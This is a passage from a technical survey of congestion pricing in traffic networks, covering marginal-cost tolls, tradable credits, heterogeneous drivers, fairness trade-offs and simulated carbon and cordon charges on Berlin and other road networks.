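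Whether the shortcut works depends on the target. Total travel time T can fall and then rise as the price increases, so the equilibrium at one price doesn't show whether the price with the lowest T is higher or lower. An authority that wants to minimise T, or some weighted sum of T and G, may have to compute equilibria over the whole range of prices.

Halving also fails if load-dependent factors make G rise with the price. In the earlier example where a high price pushes travellers onto a Braess link, G dips briefly before it rises, and it meets a budget of 6.9 only at prices between about 0.18 and 0.22. A search that started at λ = 1/2 would find G over budget and move to higher prices, none of which meet the budget.

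Even finding an equilibrium at one given price becomes hard if one group's travel time depends on where another group drives. Griesbach and colleagues show this by turning a two-player game with n strategies per player into traffic on n parallel roads. Each player becomes a group with one unit of traffic, and each strategy becomes a road. The share of a group's traffic on a road is the probability that the player chooses that strategy, and the group's travel time on the road is the strategy's expected cost against the other player's current mix. The Wardrop equilibria of this traffic are the Nash equilibria of the game. Finding one is PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm. The fixed-point proof that every feasible budget has a price also applies to such networks, so the authority may know that a price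 exists but have no practical way to compute it.

### Tradable credits

An authority can avoid searching for a price by issuing tradable credits, which fix the quantity of harm and let a market set the price. Yang and Wang (2011), in *Managing network mobility with tradable credits*, show that the resulting road loads are unique, whether demand is fixed or elastic.

In a market equilibrium, travellers choose cheapest paths at the credit price λ and use no more than the B credits available. If some credits remain unused, the price is zero, since anyone who holds a spare credit would sell it for any positive amount. In the two-road example, where only the town road requires a credit, demand for credits at price λ is (3 − λ)/2. Suppose that each of the two units of travellers receives an equal share of the credits for free:

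| Credits issued | Credit price λ | Credits used | Cost per traveller after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 1/2 | 1.25 | 2.4375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0 | any price from 3 up | 0 | 4 |

With one credit in total, each traveller starts with half of what a trip through town requires. Travellers who drive through town spend 2 units of time and pay 1/2 for the other half, while those who take the bypass spend 3 and earn 1/2 by selling their share. Everyone's total cost is 2.5, the same as without any scheme, but traffic in town is a third lower. A charge of 1 produces the same loads, but every traveller's total cost is then 3 unless the authority returns the revenue.

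If demand unexpectedly rises from 2 to 3, the load in town grows from 1 to 1.5 under a fixed price of 1. With one credit instead, the load stays at 1 and the credit price doubles to 2.

As the last row of the table shows, the market price need not be unique. Griesbach and colleagues prove that the possible prices always form an interval, from the lowest price at which some equilibrium uses at most B credits to the highest at which some equilibrium uses at least B. The interval has positive length where G stays flat over a range of prices, which can also happen with a positive number of credits. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses among three roads with travel times x, 1 + x and 5 + x, where x is the load on each, and the roads require 2, 1 and 0 credits. Between λ = 2 and λ = 3, everybody takes the middle road, so if the authority issues one credit, any price in this range clears the market.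 The loads are the same throughout, but someone who buys credits pays more at the higher price. For piecewise linear travel times, the halving search finds both ends of the interval in polynomial time.

### Tolls for traffic that changes over time

All these results describe a steady state. In a dynamic flow, traffic enters roads at varying rates and takes time to move through them. A common dynamic model is economist William Vickrey's 1969 bottleneck model, in which each road has a fixed transit time and a capacity, and vehicles beyond the capacity queue.

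If time is divided into discrete steps, each road at each step can be treated as a separate edge, and the static theory of tolls applies. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) treat continuous time and allow a separate toll for every road at every moment. They again fix travel times at their values under the desired flow and minimise the travellers' total cost.

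Freezing the travel times creates a new problem when a queue shrinks and nobody joins it. The waiting time then falls by one minute per minute, so hypothetical drivers who entered during that period at the frozen travel times would all leave the road at the same instant, which is not a meaningful flow. Graf and colleagues therefore restrict the comparison to reroutings that avoid this.

For traffic with many origins but one destination, Graf and colleagues show that tolls can enforce almost as wide a range of flows as in the static case. Suppose that every empty road takes some time to cross, the flow lasts for a limited period, and drivers care about travel time and tolls in any proportion. Tolls can then enforce any flow in which no traffic leaves the destination again. For several destinations, they prove that bounded tolls can enforce a flow exactly when it solves their minimisation problem,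 but they assume strong duality, meaning that the problem and its dual have the same optimal value.

A common price with constant externality factors amounts to a constant toll on each road. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (2025) studies such tolls in the bottleneck model, where equilibria lose some of the convenient properties they have without tolls. Graf and colleagues report that two equilibria under the same constant tolls can leave travellers with different costs, and that traffic may not reach a steady state in finite time even if it enters the network at a constant rate. In the static model, by contrast, the price alone determines what each trip costs.

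## When the priced harm is delay to other travellers

The marginal-cost toll, x_e t_e'(x_e), charges each driver for the delay they cause others on road e. When drivers pay this charge in full, their selfish route choices minimise total travel time T. The same result does not hold for every harm that grows with the load. In the earlier example, a higher price drew travellers onto a Braess link and increased the total harm.

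### Why the toll minimises total travel time

Road e contributes x_e t_e(x_e) to T. As its load grows, this contribution rises at the rate

t_e(x_e) + x_e t_e'(x_e).

Drivers already bear part of the increase in T that they cause, namely their own travel time t_e(x_e). The toll charges them for the rest, so their priced cost equals the whole increase.

Integrating this priced cost from zero to x_e gives x_e t_e(x_e), so the Beckmann potential of the tolled network is T. The equilibria therefore minimise T if x_e t_e(x_e) is convex on every road, as it is under the formula that planners use. Cole and colleagues trace the idea of the toll to Pigou in 1920 and credit Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten with the result.

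An authority can let each road's toll vary with its current load, which requires knowing only that road's travel-time function. Or it can calculate the best loads in advance and fix each road's toll at the value for those loads. The best loads are then an equilibrium, and the only one if travel times strictly increase with load. But fixed tolls are no longer right when demand changes.

In the two-road example, the town road takes 1 + x₁, the bypass takes 2 + x₂ and demand is 2. Both slopes are 1, so each road's marginal-cost toll equals its load. The priced costs, 1 + 2x₁ and 2 + 2x₂, are equal at loads of 1.25 and 0.75, and T falls from 5 to 4.875. A constant charge of 1/2 on the town road alone produces the same loads, because only the difference between the tolls affects route choice. The marginal-cost tolls raise 2.125, while the single charge raises 0.625.

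### Charging too little or too much

Suppose the authority charges s times the marginal-cost toll. The priced cost of a road is then

t_e + s x_e t_e' = (1 − s) t_e + s (t_e + x_e t_e'),

so the equilibria minimise

(1 − s)Φ + sT.

For s between 0 and 1, this requires the same convexity as before. For s above 1, the weight on Φ is negative, and keeping the priced cost from falling as the load grows requires a stronger condition. Convexity of each travel-time function itself is sufficient.

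Under these conditions, T never rises as s increases to 1 and never falls as s increases further. The proof again compares two equilibria. Let s₁ < s₂, and write ΔΦ and ΔT for the changes in Φ and T from the equilibrium at s₁ to the one at s₂. Each equilibrium minimises its own objective, so

(1 − s₁)ΔΦ + s₁ΔT ≥ 0,

(1 − s₂)ΔΦ + s₂ΔT ≤ 0.

If neither scale exceeds 1, we multiply the upper inequality by 1 − s₂ and the lower one by 1 − s₁, then subtract. ΔΦ cancels, leaving (s₁ − s₂)ΔT ≥ 0, so T cannot have risen. If both scales are at least 1, we multiply by s₂ − 1 and s₁ − 1 instead and get (s₂ − s₁)ΔT ≥ 0, so T cannot have fallen.

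In the two-road example, the priced costs are equal when x₁ − x₂ = 1/(1 + s), which gives

T = 5 − s / (2(1 + s)²).

| Scale s | Load on town road | T | Cost per traveller, with toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 1.333 | 4.889 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 4.875 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 4.889 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 4.92 | 6.5 |

Doubling the correct toll does as much damage as halving it. As s grows without limit, T rises back towards 5 but never reaches it.

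This protection fails if a toll can push drivers onto a road that nobody would otherwise use. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between a road that takes time x at load x and a road that always takes 2. Without a toll, everyone takes the faster road and T is 1, the lowest possible value. At s = 3, half the drivers move to the slow road and T rises to 1.25.

Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021) use the same objective, with s between 0 and 1, in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*. They are concerned that the flow with the lowest T can be unfair. In Pigou's example, half the travellers take twice as long as the other half under that flow. A partial toll gives up some of the time saving to keep travel times closer together.

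They prove limits on both effects. If travel times are polynomials of degree at most m with nonnegative coefficients, the marginal-cost toll on a road is at most m times its travel time. When the toll is scaled by s, the priced cost is therefore between 1 and 1 + sm times the travel time. All used routes between the same two places have the same priced cost, so no traveller between them takes more than 1 + sm times as long as another. For the planners' formula, which has degree 4, a scale of 1/4 ensures that no traveller takes more than twice as long as another making the same trip.

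For efficiency, let x* be the flow with the lowest T and Φ₀ the lowest value of Φ. Comparing the equilibrium at s with x* shows that T exceeds its minimum by at most

((1 − s)/s) × (Φ(x*) − Φ₀).

At s = 1/2 in the two-road example, this allows an excess of 0.0625, and the actual excess is about 0.014.

Jalota and colleagues also conclude from numerical experiments that T need not change monotonically with s. The two inequalities rule out any rise in T up to s = 1 for exact equilibria. Rises in the computed curves must therefore come from the approximate solver, which they stopped after 100 iterations.

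### When payments count as a loss

A toll that minimises travel time can still leave travellers worse off. In the two-road example, the full marginal-cost toll saves each traveller 0.0625 units of time on average, but raises each traveller's total cost from 2.5 to 3.5. Cole and colleagues therefore ask what tolls can achieve if the authority does not return the money, in the case of one origin and one destination.

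If travel times are straight-line functions of load, marginal-cost tolls never reduce the travellers' total cost, counting both time and tolls. A road with travel time ax + b has priced cost 2ax + b under the toll, so at half the load its priced cost equals its original travel time at full load. If demand and every load are halved, each traveller's cost with tolls is therefore the same as at full demand without them. By Hall's result, more demand never reduces each traveller's cost, so tolls at full demand cannot leave travellers better off.

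In the two-road example, one unit of traffic under the toll splits into 0.75 and 0.25, and the delay plus toll for each trip is 2.5. With two units of traffic, that total is 2.5 without the toll and 3.5 with it.

The result extends to travel times of the form ax^p + b if p is the same on every road, which includes the planners' formula with its usual exponent of 4. Cole and colleagues did find that marginal-cost tolls can reduce total cost in a version of Braess's network, but they call the example contrived, and its travel times resemble step functions.

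Other tolls can do better, as in the Braess network where a charge on the link cuts everyone's cost by a quarter. How much they can gain depends on the travel times:

| Travel-time functions | Largest factor by which any tolls can cut travellers' cost |
|---|---|
| straight lines | 4/3 |
| polynomials of degree at most p | grows in proportion to p/log p |
| any continuous, nondecreasing functions | half the number of junctions, rounded down |

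The limits for straight lines and polynomials come from the price of anarchy. At best, tolls replace the selfish flow with the flow that minimises T, without anyone having to pay.

When the travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic, closing roads works as well as any toll. As long as the same routes stay in use, changing one toll changes travellers' cost at a constant rate. The authority can therefore move that toll in whichever direction does not raise the cost, until the toll reaches zero or a road empties. Repeating this leaves every road either toll-free or unused.

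With other travel times, a toll can beat every possible closure. Suppose Braess's network has a demand of 2 and a link that takes no time. The two roads that previously had a constant travel time now each take 1 up to a load of 1/2, above which the time rises very steeply to 2. The other two roads take no time up to a load of 1.5 and reach 1 at a load of 2. If the link is free, everybody uses it and each trip takes 2. If the authority closes it, each trip still takes 2, because each of the steep roads now carries one unit. With a toll of 1 on the link, one unit of traffic uses it and half a unit takes each of the other routes. Link users pay 1 and travel in no time, while everyone else pays nothing and travels for 1. The toll therefore halves everybody's travel time plus toll, from 2 to 1, by keeping some but not all of the traffic on the link.

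Toll payments are a transfer, so the authority can return them to travellers. In the two-road example, an equal share of the revenue from the full marginal-cost tolls is 1.0625 per traveller, which lowers the cost from 3.5 to 2.4375 and leaves everybody better off than at 2.5. The refund must not depend on the route, or it would cancel the incentive to switch. With several origins and destinations, an equal refund may still leave some groups worse off, since those without an uncongested route can pay far more than they get back.

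Cole and colleagues accept this reply where refunds are feasible. Their results concern cases where refunds are too expensive or difficult to organise, or where the charge is something other than money, such as a deliberate delay.

### Drivers who respond differently to the same toll

As before, a driver with weight w treats a toll of τ as w × τ units of time. If everyone has the same weight and the authority multiplies marginal-cost tolls by k, the effective scale is s = kw. If the authority knows w, it can choose k = 1/w so that s = 1. If weights vary, no single k is right for everyone, and drivers with different weights can interact badly.

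*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) shows how tolls can then slow traffic down. In one case from the proof, two units of traffic can use a Braess network or a separate direct road that always takes 3. In the Braess network, the connecting link takes no time, each of the two congestible roads takes a time equal to its load, and each of the other two roads always takes 1.125. Half the drivers have weight 1 and half have weight 1/8.

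| | No toll | Marginal-cost tolls |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the route over the link | 0.25 | 1 (all with weight 1/8) |
| Drivers on the two other Braess routes | 1.75 | 0 |
| Drivers on the direct road | 0 | 1 (all with weight 1) |
| T | 4.5 | 5 |

The tolls push the sensitive travellers onto the slow direct road. This frees space on the congestible roads, and travellers who are barely sensitive to the tolls fill it by taking the link, a route that uses both roads. If everyone had weight 1, the same tolls would reduce T to about 4.24, the lowest possible value.

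Other tolls of this kind have the same problem. Brown and Marden consider rules that set each road's toll from that road's travel-time function and load alone. Such rules are attractive because the tolls need not be redesigned when a road elsewhere opens or closes. But if some drivers may have weights arbitrarily close to zero, any such rule that improves the price of anarchy over all networks must increase T in some network.

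Parallel roads are safer. There, a rule of this kind never increases T, whatever the mix of drivers, exactly when it charges

κ₁ t_e(x_e) + κ₂ x_e t_e'(x_e)

with suitable constants κ₁ and κ₂. A driver with weight w responds to this as to a marginal-cost toll with scale

wκ₂ / (1 + wκ₁),

because multiplying all of a driver's costs by the same number does not change the driver's choice. The constants are suitable if this scale is never negative and never above 1, and 1 + wκ₁ is positive, for every possible weight. For a plain scaled toll, with κ₁ = 0, this means that k must not exceed 1 divided by the highest weight. In other words, the authority must set the toll for the drivers who care most about money, and everyone else then pays too little to correct their behaviour fully.

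Adding a large multiple of the travel time to the toll solves much of this problem. Suppose κ₁ = κ₂ = 100 and weights range from 0.1 to 1. The effective scales then range from about 0.91 to 0.99, so everyone responds almost as if the toll were right. But the toll is at least 100 times the travel time, so the scheme needs a refund and is hard to imagine on a real road.

### The best scale for parallel roads

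An authority that wants moderate tolls may accept some overcharging in return for a better guarantee. Brown and Marden, in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, find the best scale when the roads are parallel, travel times are straight-line functions of load, and every road carries traffic without a toll. If weights lie between w_L and w_U, the best factor is

k = 1/√(w_L w_U).

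Start with drivers who all have the same weight, so that the scale is s = kw. Setting the priced costs equal shows that every load is a straight-line function of z = 1/(1 + s). T is quadratic in the loads and therefore also in z. Its minimum is at s = 1, which is z = 1/2, so T is the same at equal distances on either side of z = 1/2. In particular, it approaches its value without a toll, T₀, as the scale grows without limit. It follows that

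T = T₀ − Θ × s/(1 + s)²,

where Θ is a nonnegative number that depends on the network. In the two-road example, T₀ = 5 and Θ = 1/2.

The fraction s/(1 + s)² is largest at s = 1 and has the same value at s and 1/s. The authority therefore does best when the lowest scale, kw_L, is the reciprocal of the highest, kw_U. This gives the factor above, and the worst scales are √(w_L/w_U) and its reciprocal.

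To turn this into a guarantee, note that the lowest possible total travel time is T₀ − Θ/4. Because T₀ is at most 4/3 of this minimum, Θ is at most T₀. The ratio of T to its minimum is therefore at most

(4/3) × (1 − √r/(1 + √r)²), where r = w_L/w_U.

If all weights are equal, the guarantee is 1, so the toll is optimal. As the ratio of lowest to highest weight approaches zero, the guarantee approaches the untolled value of 4/3. If the highest weight is ten times the lowest, the guarantee is 1.09.

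The guarantee is no worse when drivers have different weights. Drivers who care least about money take the roads that are quickest when empty, where the tolls are highest. With two roads, a single weight marks the boundary between the groups, and the loads are the same as if every driver had that weight. With more roads, there is one boundary for each pair of neighbouring roads. T is convex in the corresponding values of z, so it is highest when each boundary weight is at one end of the possible range. Brown and Marden compare these extreme cases and find that, with the best factor, none is worse than the case where every driver has the lowest weight.

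Suppose weights in the two-road example range from 1/4 to 4. The best factor is k = 1, which keeps T at or below 4.92 for any mix of drivers. T can reach 4.97 if the authority instead sets the toll for the most sensitive drivers (k = 1/4) or the least sensitive (k = 4).

### What more information is worth

The condition that every road carries traffic when there are no tolls excludes cases like the unused slow road above. In *Value of Information in Incentive Design*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden drop this condition and compare what an authority can guarantee with different kinds of information. They study two parallel roads where travel time is a straight-line function of traffic and tolls are a multiple of the marginal cost. The table gives upper limits on the ratio of T to its minimum when the highest weight is ten times the lowest.

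| What the authority knows about the weights | It knows only each road's own travel times | It knows the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| only that they are positive | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| the lowest and highest | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| the lowest, highest and average | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| the full distribution | 1.14 | 1 |

An authority that knows the range of weights gains more from learning about the network than from learning the average weight. Without knowledge of the network, knowing the full distribution of weights is no more useful than knowing the average. If the authority knows nothing about the drivers, knowing the network may not help at all. These comparisons are based on worst-case guarantees, so the most useful information could be different in a particular town.

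An authority can also pay drivers to avoid congested roads instead of charging them to use those roads. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) compares tolls and subsidies capped at a given share of a road's travel time. If all drivers respond alike, subsidies have the better guarantee. For example, if tolls are capped at 50% of travel time, dividing every road's cost (travel time plus toll) by 1.5 leaves route choices unchanged but turns the tolls into subsidies of at most a third of the travel time. Subsidies with a lower cap can therefore produce the same route choices as the tolls.

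If drivers' weights vary and the authority does not know them, the guarantee for subsidies weakens faster than the one for tolls. Very large tolls can make these differences almost irrelevant, as in the example with κ₁ = κ₂ = 100. Ferguson and colleagues prove that no subsidy, however large, can do this.

### Optional fees for priority

Drivers may object less to a charge that they can decline. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026) models roads on which everyone can travel free of charge, but those who pay a fee go first. The paper assumes that travellers pass through a road one after another, with delay increasing in a straight line, and it counts the average delay of each group. If a road carries v priority users and r regular users, their costs are

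av/2 + b + fee for priority users, and av + ar/2 + b for regular users.

Regular users wait behind all priority users, whereas priority users wait only behind each other.

Suppose the authority sets each road's fee equal to the marginal externality cost at the best load x*, which is ax*/2 in this model. If everyone pays, a trip on the road costs ax* + b, including the fee. A traveller who refuses to pay waits behind everyone else, which also costs ax* + b, so refusing brings no gain. Travellers therefore face the same costs as under a compulsory marginal-cost toll. The paper proves that every equilibrium with these fees minimises total travel time.

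The choice is only partly voluntary, since those who decline the fee lose time instead. The authority can also do less with fees than with tolls, because a high fee cannot close a road that people can still use for free.

The fee has to vary by road. The paper constructs networks in which the best uniform fee leaves total travel time at almost 4/3 of its minimum. Each network has one route with a constant time and many parallel routes made of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more short roads joined end to end. The right fee per road halves each time the number of roads in a route doubles, so any single fee is far too high for some routes and far too low for others. Offering priority on only some roads does not help.

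### Travellers who can stay at home

With fixed demand, only differences between route tolls matter. If people can also stay at home, the level of the toll matters too. A trip is worth making only if its value to the traveller exceeds the travel time plus the delay it causes others. The full marginal-cost toll makes each traveller face this comparison.

Suppose two units of people could use a single road whose travel time equals its load, and the values they place on the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a toll, everyone with a value above 1 travels, so the load is 1. The net value, which is the total value of the trips minus the total travel time, is 1/2. With the marginal-cost toll, only people with values above 4/3 travel, so the load falls to 2/3 and the net value rises to 2/3. But the toll raises 4/9 in revenue, which leaves travellers with only 2/9, down from 1/2. As a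 group, they gain only if the authority returns most of the revenue to them.

*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) generalises this to people who choose among several destinations, including staying at home, and may value each one differently. It shows that marginal-cost tolls still produce the best outcome if each person's benefit is the value of the destination minus the priced cost, and x_e t_e(x_e) is convex on every road. If roads or destinations have strict capacity limits, the authority must add a price for each limit that binds.

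In the example, nine units of people choose between two destinations. Each person's values for the two destinations are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 3. The travel times on the roads to the two destinations are 33 + 6x₁ and 4x₂.

| | No toll | Marginal-cost tolls |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers to destination 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Travellers to destination 2 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Travel time to destination 1 | 36 | 45 |
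| Travel time to destination 2 | 34 | 28 |
| Toll to destination 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Toll to destination 2 | 0 | 28 |
| T | 307 | 286 |

Without tolls, people choose destination 1 only if they value it at least 2 more than destination 2, because the trip takes 2 longer. With tolls, the difference in priced cost is 57 − 56 = 1, so more people go to the destination they prefer, even though the trip there now takes 17 longer.

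### A few large players

In all these models, each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. If a few players each make up a large share, marginal-cost tolls can make the outcome much worse than it would be with no toll.

Suppose two convoys that cannot split up each choose between a north road and a south road. The travel time on each road equals the number of convoys on it. The first convoy starts and ends its trip beside the north road, and the second beside the south road. Either convoy can use the other road, but the connecting roads add 1.5 to its travel time.

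Without tolls, a convoy needs at most 2 on its own road and at least 2.5 on the other road. Each convoy therefore takes its own road, whatever the other convoy does, and T = 2.

Each convoy now pays a toll equal to the delay it causes the other, which is 1 if they share a road and 0 if they do not. Each convoy using its own road is still an equilibrium, but so is each using the wrong one. In the second equilibrium, each trip takes 2.5 and incurs no toll. A convoy that switched to its own road would share it with the other, so its trip would take 2 and its toll would be 1, for a total of 3. Both convoys therefore stay on the wrong roads, and T = 5.

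With the toll, when a player switches routes, their priced cost changes by exactly as much as T does. If one convoy returns to its own road, T rises from 5 to 5.5, so neither convoy moves alone, although T would fall to 2 if both did. Negligible travellers cannot get stuck this way. If each convoy were a unit of independent drivers, a driver on the wrong road would have a priced cost of 3.5 (a travel time of 2.5 plus a toll of 1). Returning to their own road would reduce this to 2, because a single car would hardly add to the traffic there.

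## Simulated charges on models of real road networks

The proofs establish that a higher price never raises the total externality when the factors are constant, but they don't give the size of any reduction. A charge might cut a city's emissions by 1% or by 30%, depending on how much longer the quick routes are than the short ones and how many drivers can choose between them. To estimate the cut, researchers take a model of a real city's roads and trips and compute its equilibrium at many prices.

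Griesbach and colleagues did this for seven networks:

| Network | Junctions | Roads | Origin-destination pairs | Travellers | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 528 | 360,600 | 134 |
| Berlin Friedrichshain | 224 | 523 | 506 | 11,205 | 8 |
| Berlin Prenzlauer Berg | 352 | 749 | 1,406 | 16,660 | 79 |
| Berlin Tiergarten | 359 | 766 | 644 | 10,755 | 15 |
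| Anaheim | 416 | 914 | 1,406 | 104,694 | 16 |
| Winnipeg | 1,040 | 2,836 | 4,344 | 64,775 | 1,176 |
| Berlin Center | 12,981 | 28,376 | 49,688 | 168,222 | 853 |

Travel times follow the formula planners usually use, in which the delay grows with the fourth power of the load. A road's length stands in for the emissions of a car that uses it, so gradients, road types and stop-and-go traffic do not affect the estimate. The price is in minutes per kilometre, which avoids having to choose a value of time.

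### The Frank-Wolfe method

The exact tracing algorithm only works for formulas made of straight pieces, which rules out the fourth-power formula, so Griesbach and colleagues approximated the equilibrium at 101 prices per network with the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step, the method holds all priced costs fixed and computes the loads that would result if everyone took a cheapest path. It then moves the current loads towards these new loads by the fraction that lowers the potential most.

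In the example with the town road and the bypass, suppose all the traffic starts on the town road and there is no charge. The bypass is quicker, so the method's target is a flow with everyone on the bypass. The best share to move is a quarter, which leaves a load of 1.5 on the town road and 0.5 on the bypass. Here one step reaches the equilibrium, but large networks need many. Boyles and colleagues contrast the method with an older one that moves a fixed share at each step, however close the traffic is to equilibrium.

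Each step needs only shortest-path searches, which computers do very quickly. *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for traffic assignment* (2025) adds that the method can store just the load on each road. Storing complete routes could require hundreds for every origin-destination pair.

Griesbach and colleagues stopped computing each equilibrium when the relative gap, a standard measure of the distance from equilibrium, was below one part in a million. Emissions never rise as the price rises, so at any price between two sampled prices they must lie between the two computed values, apart from this small error. Total travel time isn't guaranteed to move in only one direction as the price rises, so the samples could miss a dip over a narrow range of prices.

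### A price on every kilometre

In the Berlin Center network, the price reduces emissions by up to 4.2%, with most of the reduction coming at the lower prices in the simulated range. The other networks show roughly the same pattern. No theorem guarantees it, and in the earlier three-road example G falls faster once the country road comes into use. The pattern probably occurs in cities because drivers whose shorter route is only slightly slower switch first, while those who would lose a lot of time switch only when the price is high.

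Total travel time usually rises with the price because drivers accept slower routes to save distance. The exception is Anaheim, where it falls at first and stays below its unpriced level until the price reaches 3.8 minutes per kilometre. Total travel time can fall when drivers leave the roads where they delay others most.

In the earlier example, a carbon price of €100 a tonne was equivalent to 4.5 seconds per kilometre for the driver. A price of 3.8 minutes per kilometre is about fifty times as high, or more than €5,000 a tonne. So in the Anaheim model, any carbon price that a government is likely to set reduces both driving and total travel time.

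Even a very high price can cut Berlin's emissions by only about 4%, because drivers already take routes close to the shortest ones. With fixed demand and length as the measure of emissions, emissions are lowest when everyone takes the shortest route. In the Berlin Center network, that means 615,000 kilometres of driving, or about 3.7 kilometres per trip. Without a price, the average trip is only about 160 metres longer, since the quickest route through a city is often also the shortest. The highest simulated prices bring emissions close to the minimum, so the charge works about as well as any charge could under these assumptions.

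The 4.2% is therefore a limit on what rerouting can achieve, and a real carbon price could do more by persuading people not to drive. If one in twenty drivers, with trips of average length, took the train instead, that would save more than all the rerouting in the simulation. Griesbach and colleagues did not simulate an alternative to driving.

In another respect, the simulation may overstate the effect. At €100 a tonne, a simulated driver chooses a route that is a kilometre shorter if it takes up to 4.5 seconds longer, but not if it takes 5 seconds longer. Real drivers may not know about such a small difference, let alone act on it.

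### A charge for entering central Berlin

Griesbach and colleagues also simulated a charge for driving in central Berlin. Their zone is the area inside the Ringbahn, a circular railway line, except for the A100 motorway, which runs alongside the line and crosses it in places. As in London, drivers pay a single fee however often they enter. The fee also applies to drivers who start their trip inside the zone.

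The charge, which is meant to clean up the city centre, reduces the number of drivers in the zone by up to 2.4% and emissions there by up to 1.4%. But some drivers take longer routes around the zone, which raises total travel time by up to 0.2% and, at least if nobody gives up driving, slightly increases emissions in the network as a whole.

The effect is small mainly because many trips start or end in the zone. With fixed demand, these drivers pay whichever route they take, so the charge gives them no reason to change route. Only drivers passing through can avoid it. Emissions in the zone fall by a smaller percentage than the number of drivers there, perhaps because the trips that are easiest to divert only cut across the edge of the zone.

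Unlike the citywide price per kilometre, the entry charge leaves emissions far above their feasible minimum. Emissions in the zone could be much lower with the same trips if drivers bound for the centre took routes with fewer kilometres inside the zone. A flat fee gives them no reason to do this, but a price per kilometre driven in the zone would. The earlier result on budgets implies that such a price could meet any feasible limit on kilometres driven in the zone, although it might send still more traffic through the surrounding districts.

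### Fuel use that depends on speed

Using length as a proxy for emissions makes the externality factors constant, which guarantees that emissions fall as the price rises. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, use a more realistic measure for six US cities. In their model, a car uses the least fuel per kilometre at about 73 km/h and more than three and a half times as much at 20 km/h. Drivers minimise a weighted sum of time and fuel, which has the same effect on routes as a carbon tax.

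When fuel use depends on speed, the harm per car changes with the load, so total emissions could in principle rise with the tax. Shi and colleagues find that emissions fall, but this does not seem to hold everywhere. They report that Antúnez and Levin (2023) simulated the main roads of several cities and found that emissions can rise in some of them as more drivers choose routes by fuel use.

Shi and colleagues also predict that as the population grows, drivers who take fuel into account will increasingly crowd onto short routes, turning a few roads into bottlenecks. In their simulations, widening these roads, 0.46% of the total, cuts emissions by 3% and travel time by 28%. But the simulations fix the number of trips for a given population, so they leave out any new traffic the wider roads would attract.

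Their claim that the equilibrium is always unique when time and fuel both have positive weights is too strong. On a fast motorway, extra traffic slows cars down and saves fuel. In one of their settings, a litre of fuel counts as much as nine minutes. Time and fuel together then make a kilometre count as 1.41 minutes at 110 km/h, but only 1.15 minutes at 90 km/h. The motorway becomes more attractive as it fills up, so neither of the uniqueness proofs applies, and the computed equilibrium may be one of several. Their setting in which a litre counts as much as 15 seconds avoids this problem at ordinary speeds.

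### How much fairness costs

Jalota and colleagues measured the trade-off between fairness and total travel time under partial marginal-cost tolls on six networks: Sioux Falls, Anaheim, Massachusetts and the three Berlin districts in the table above. They varied the share s of the full toll from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and computed the equilibrium for each value.

A network's unfairness is the highest ratio, across all pairs of origin and destination, of the travel time on the slowest route in use to the time on the fastest. It is 1 when there is no toll. Their main finding is that, compared with the full toll, partial tolls can cut unfairness by half while adding at most 2% to total travel time. However, selfish routing wastes little time in these networks, so 2% could be a large part of what the full toll saves.

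In Prenzlauer Berg, unfairness is far below the theoretical limit of 1 + 4s, so an authority that relied on this limit would choose a needlessly weak toll. But unfairness can jump when s changes only slightly, because a slow route affects the ratio as soon as any traffic uses it.

Jalota and colleagues compared partial tolls with Jahn and colleagues' 2005 method, which forbids routes much longer than the shortest one. Partial tolls gave a lower total travel time at most levels of unfairness, and their running times in the paper were about 90 to 670 times shorter. When the limit on unfairness was strict, the older method sometimes produced a higher total travel time than selfish routing.

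Averaging the loads of the selfish flow and the best flow did worse than partial tolls, because the average can use only routes that already appear in one of the two flows, while a partial toll can bring other routes into use.

A single pair of places can determine a network's unfairness, even if hardly anyone takes the slow route between them. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the longest travel time in the ratio with the average. For the best flow in Pigou's example, this lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5.

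They repeated the simulations on the road networks of Anaheim, Sioux Falls, Massachusetts and Friedrichshain. For the same limit on unfairness, the average measure allowed a lower total travel time in every case except one data point in Friedrichshain. The average can never exceed the maximum, so every flow that meets a limit on the maximum also meets the same limit on the average. This guarantees only that the lowest total travel time is no higher with the average measure.

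Both measures can depend on how travellers are divided among paths, which the road loads do not determine. Su and colleagues connect two copies of Pigou's network in series. If half the travellers take the slow road twice and the others take the fast road twice, their trips take 2 and 1. If everyone takes each kind of road once, all trips take 1.5. The loads and the total travel time are the same, but the first pattern has an unfairness of 2 and the second is perfectly fair. Anyone reporting unfairness from a simulation therefore has to choose a path flow or allow for the worst one.

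### A flat toll in New York

A marginal-cost toll differs from road to road and should change with the traffic, but most cities with congestion pricing charge a flat fee. In *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026) estimate the loss from using a flat fee in New York, where most cars pay $9 to enter the charging zone during the day. Their model has no road network and treats the zone as a single area where traffic slows once there are too many cars. Commuters choose whether to drive or take the subway and when to travel. The network simulations leave out both choices, but they include the choice of route, which this model omits.

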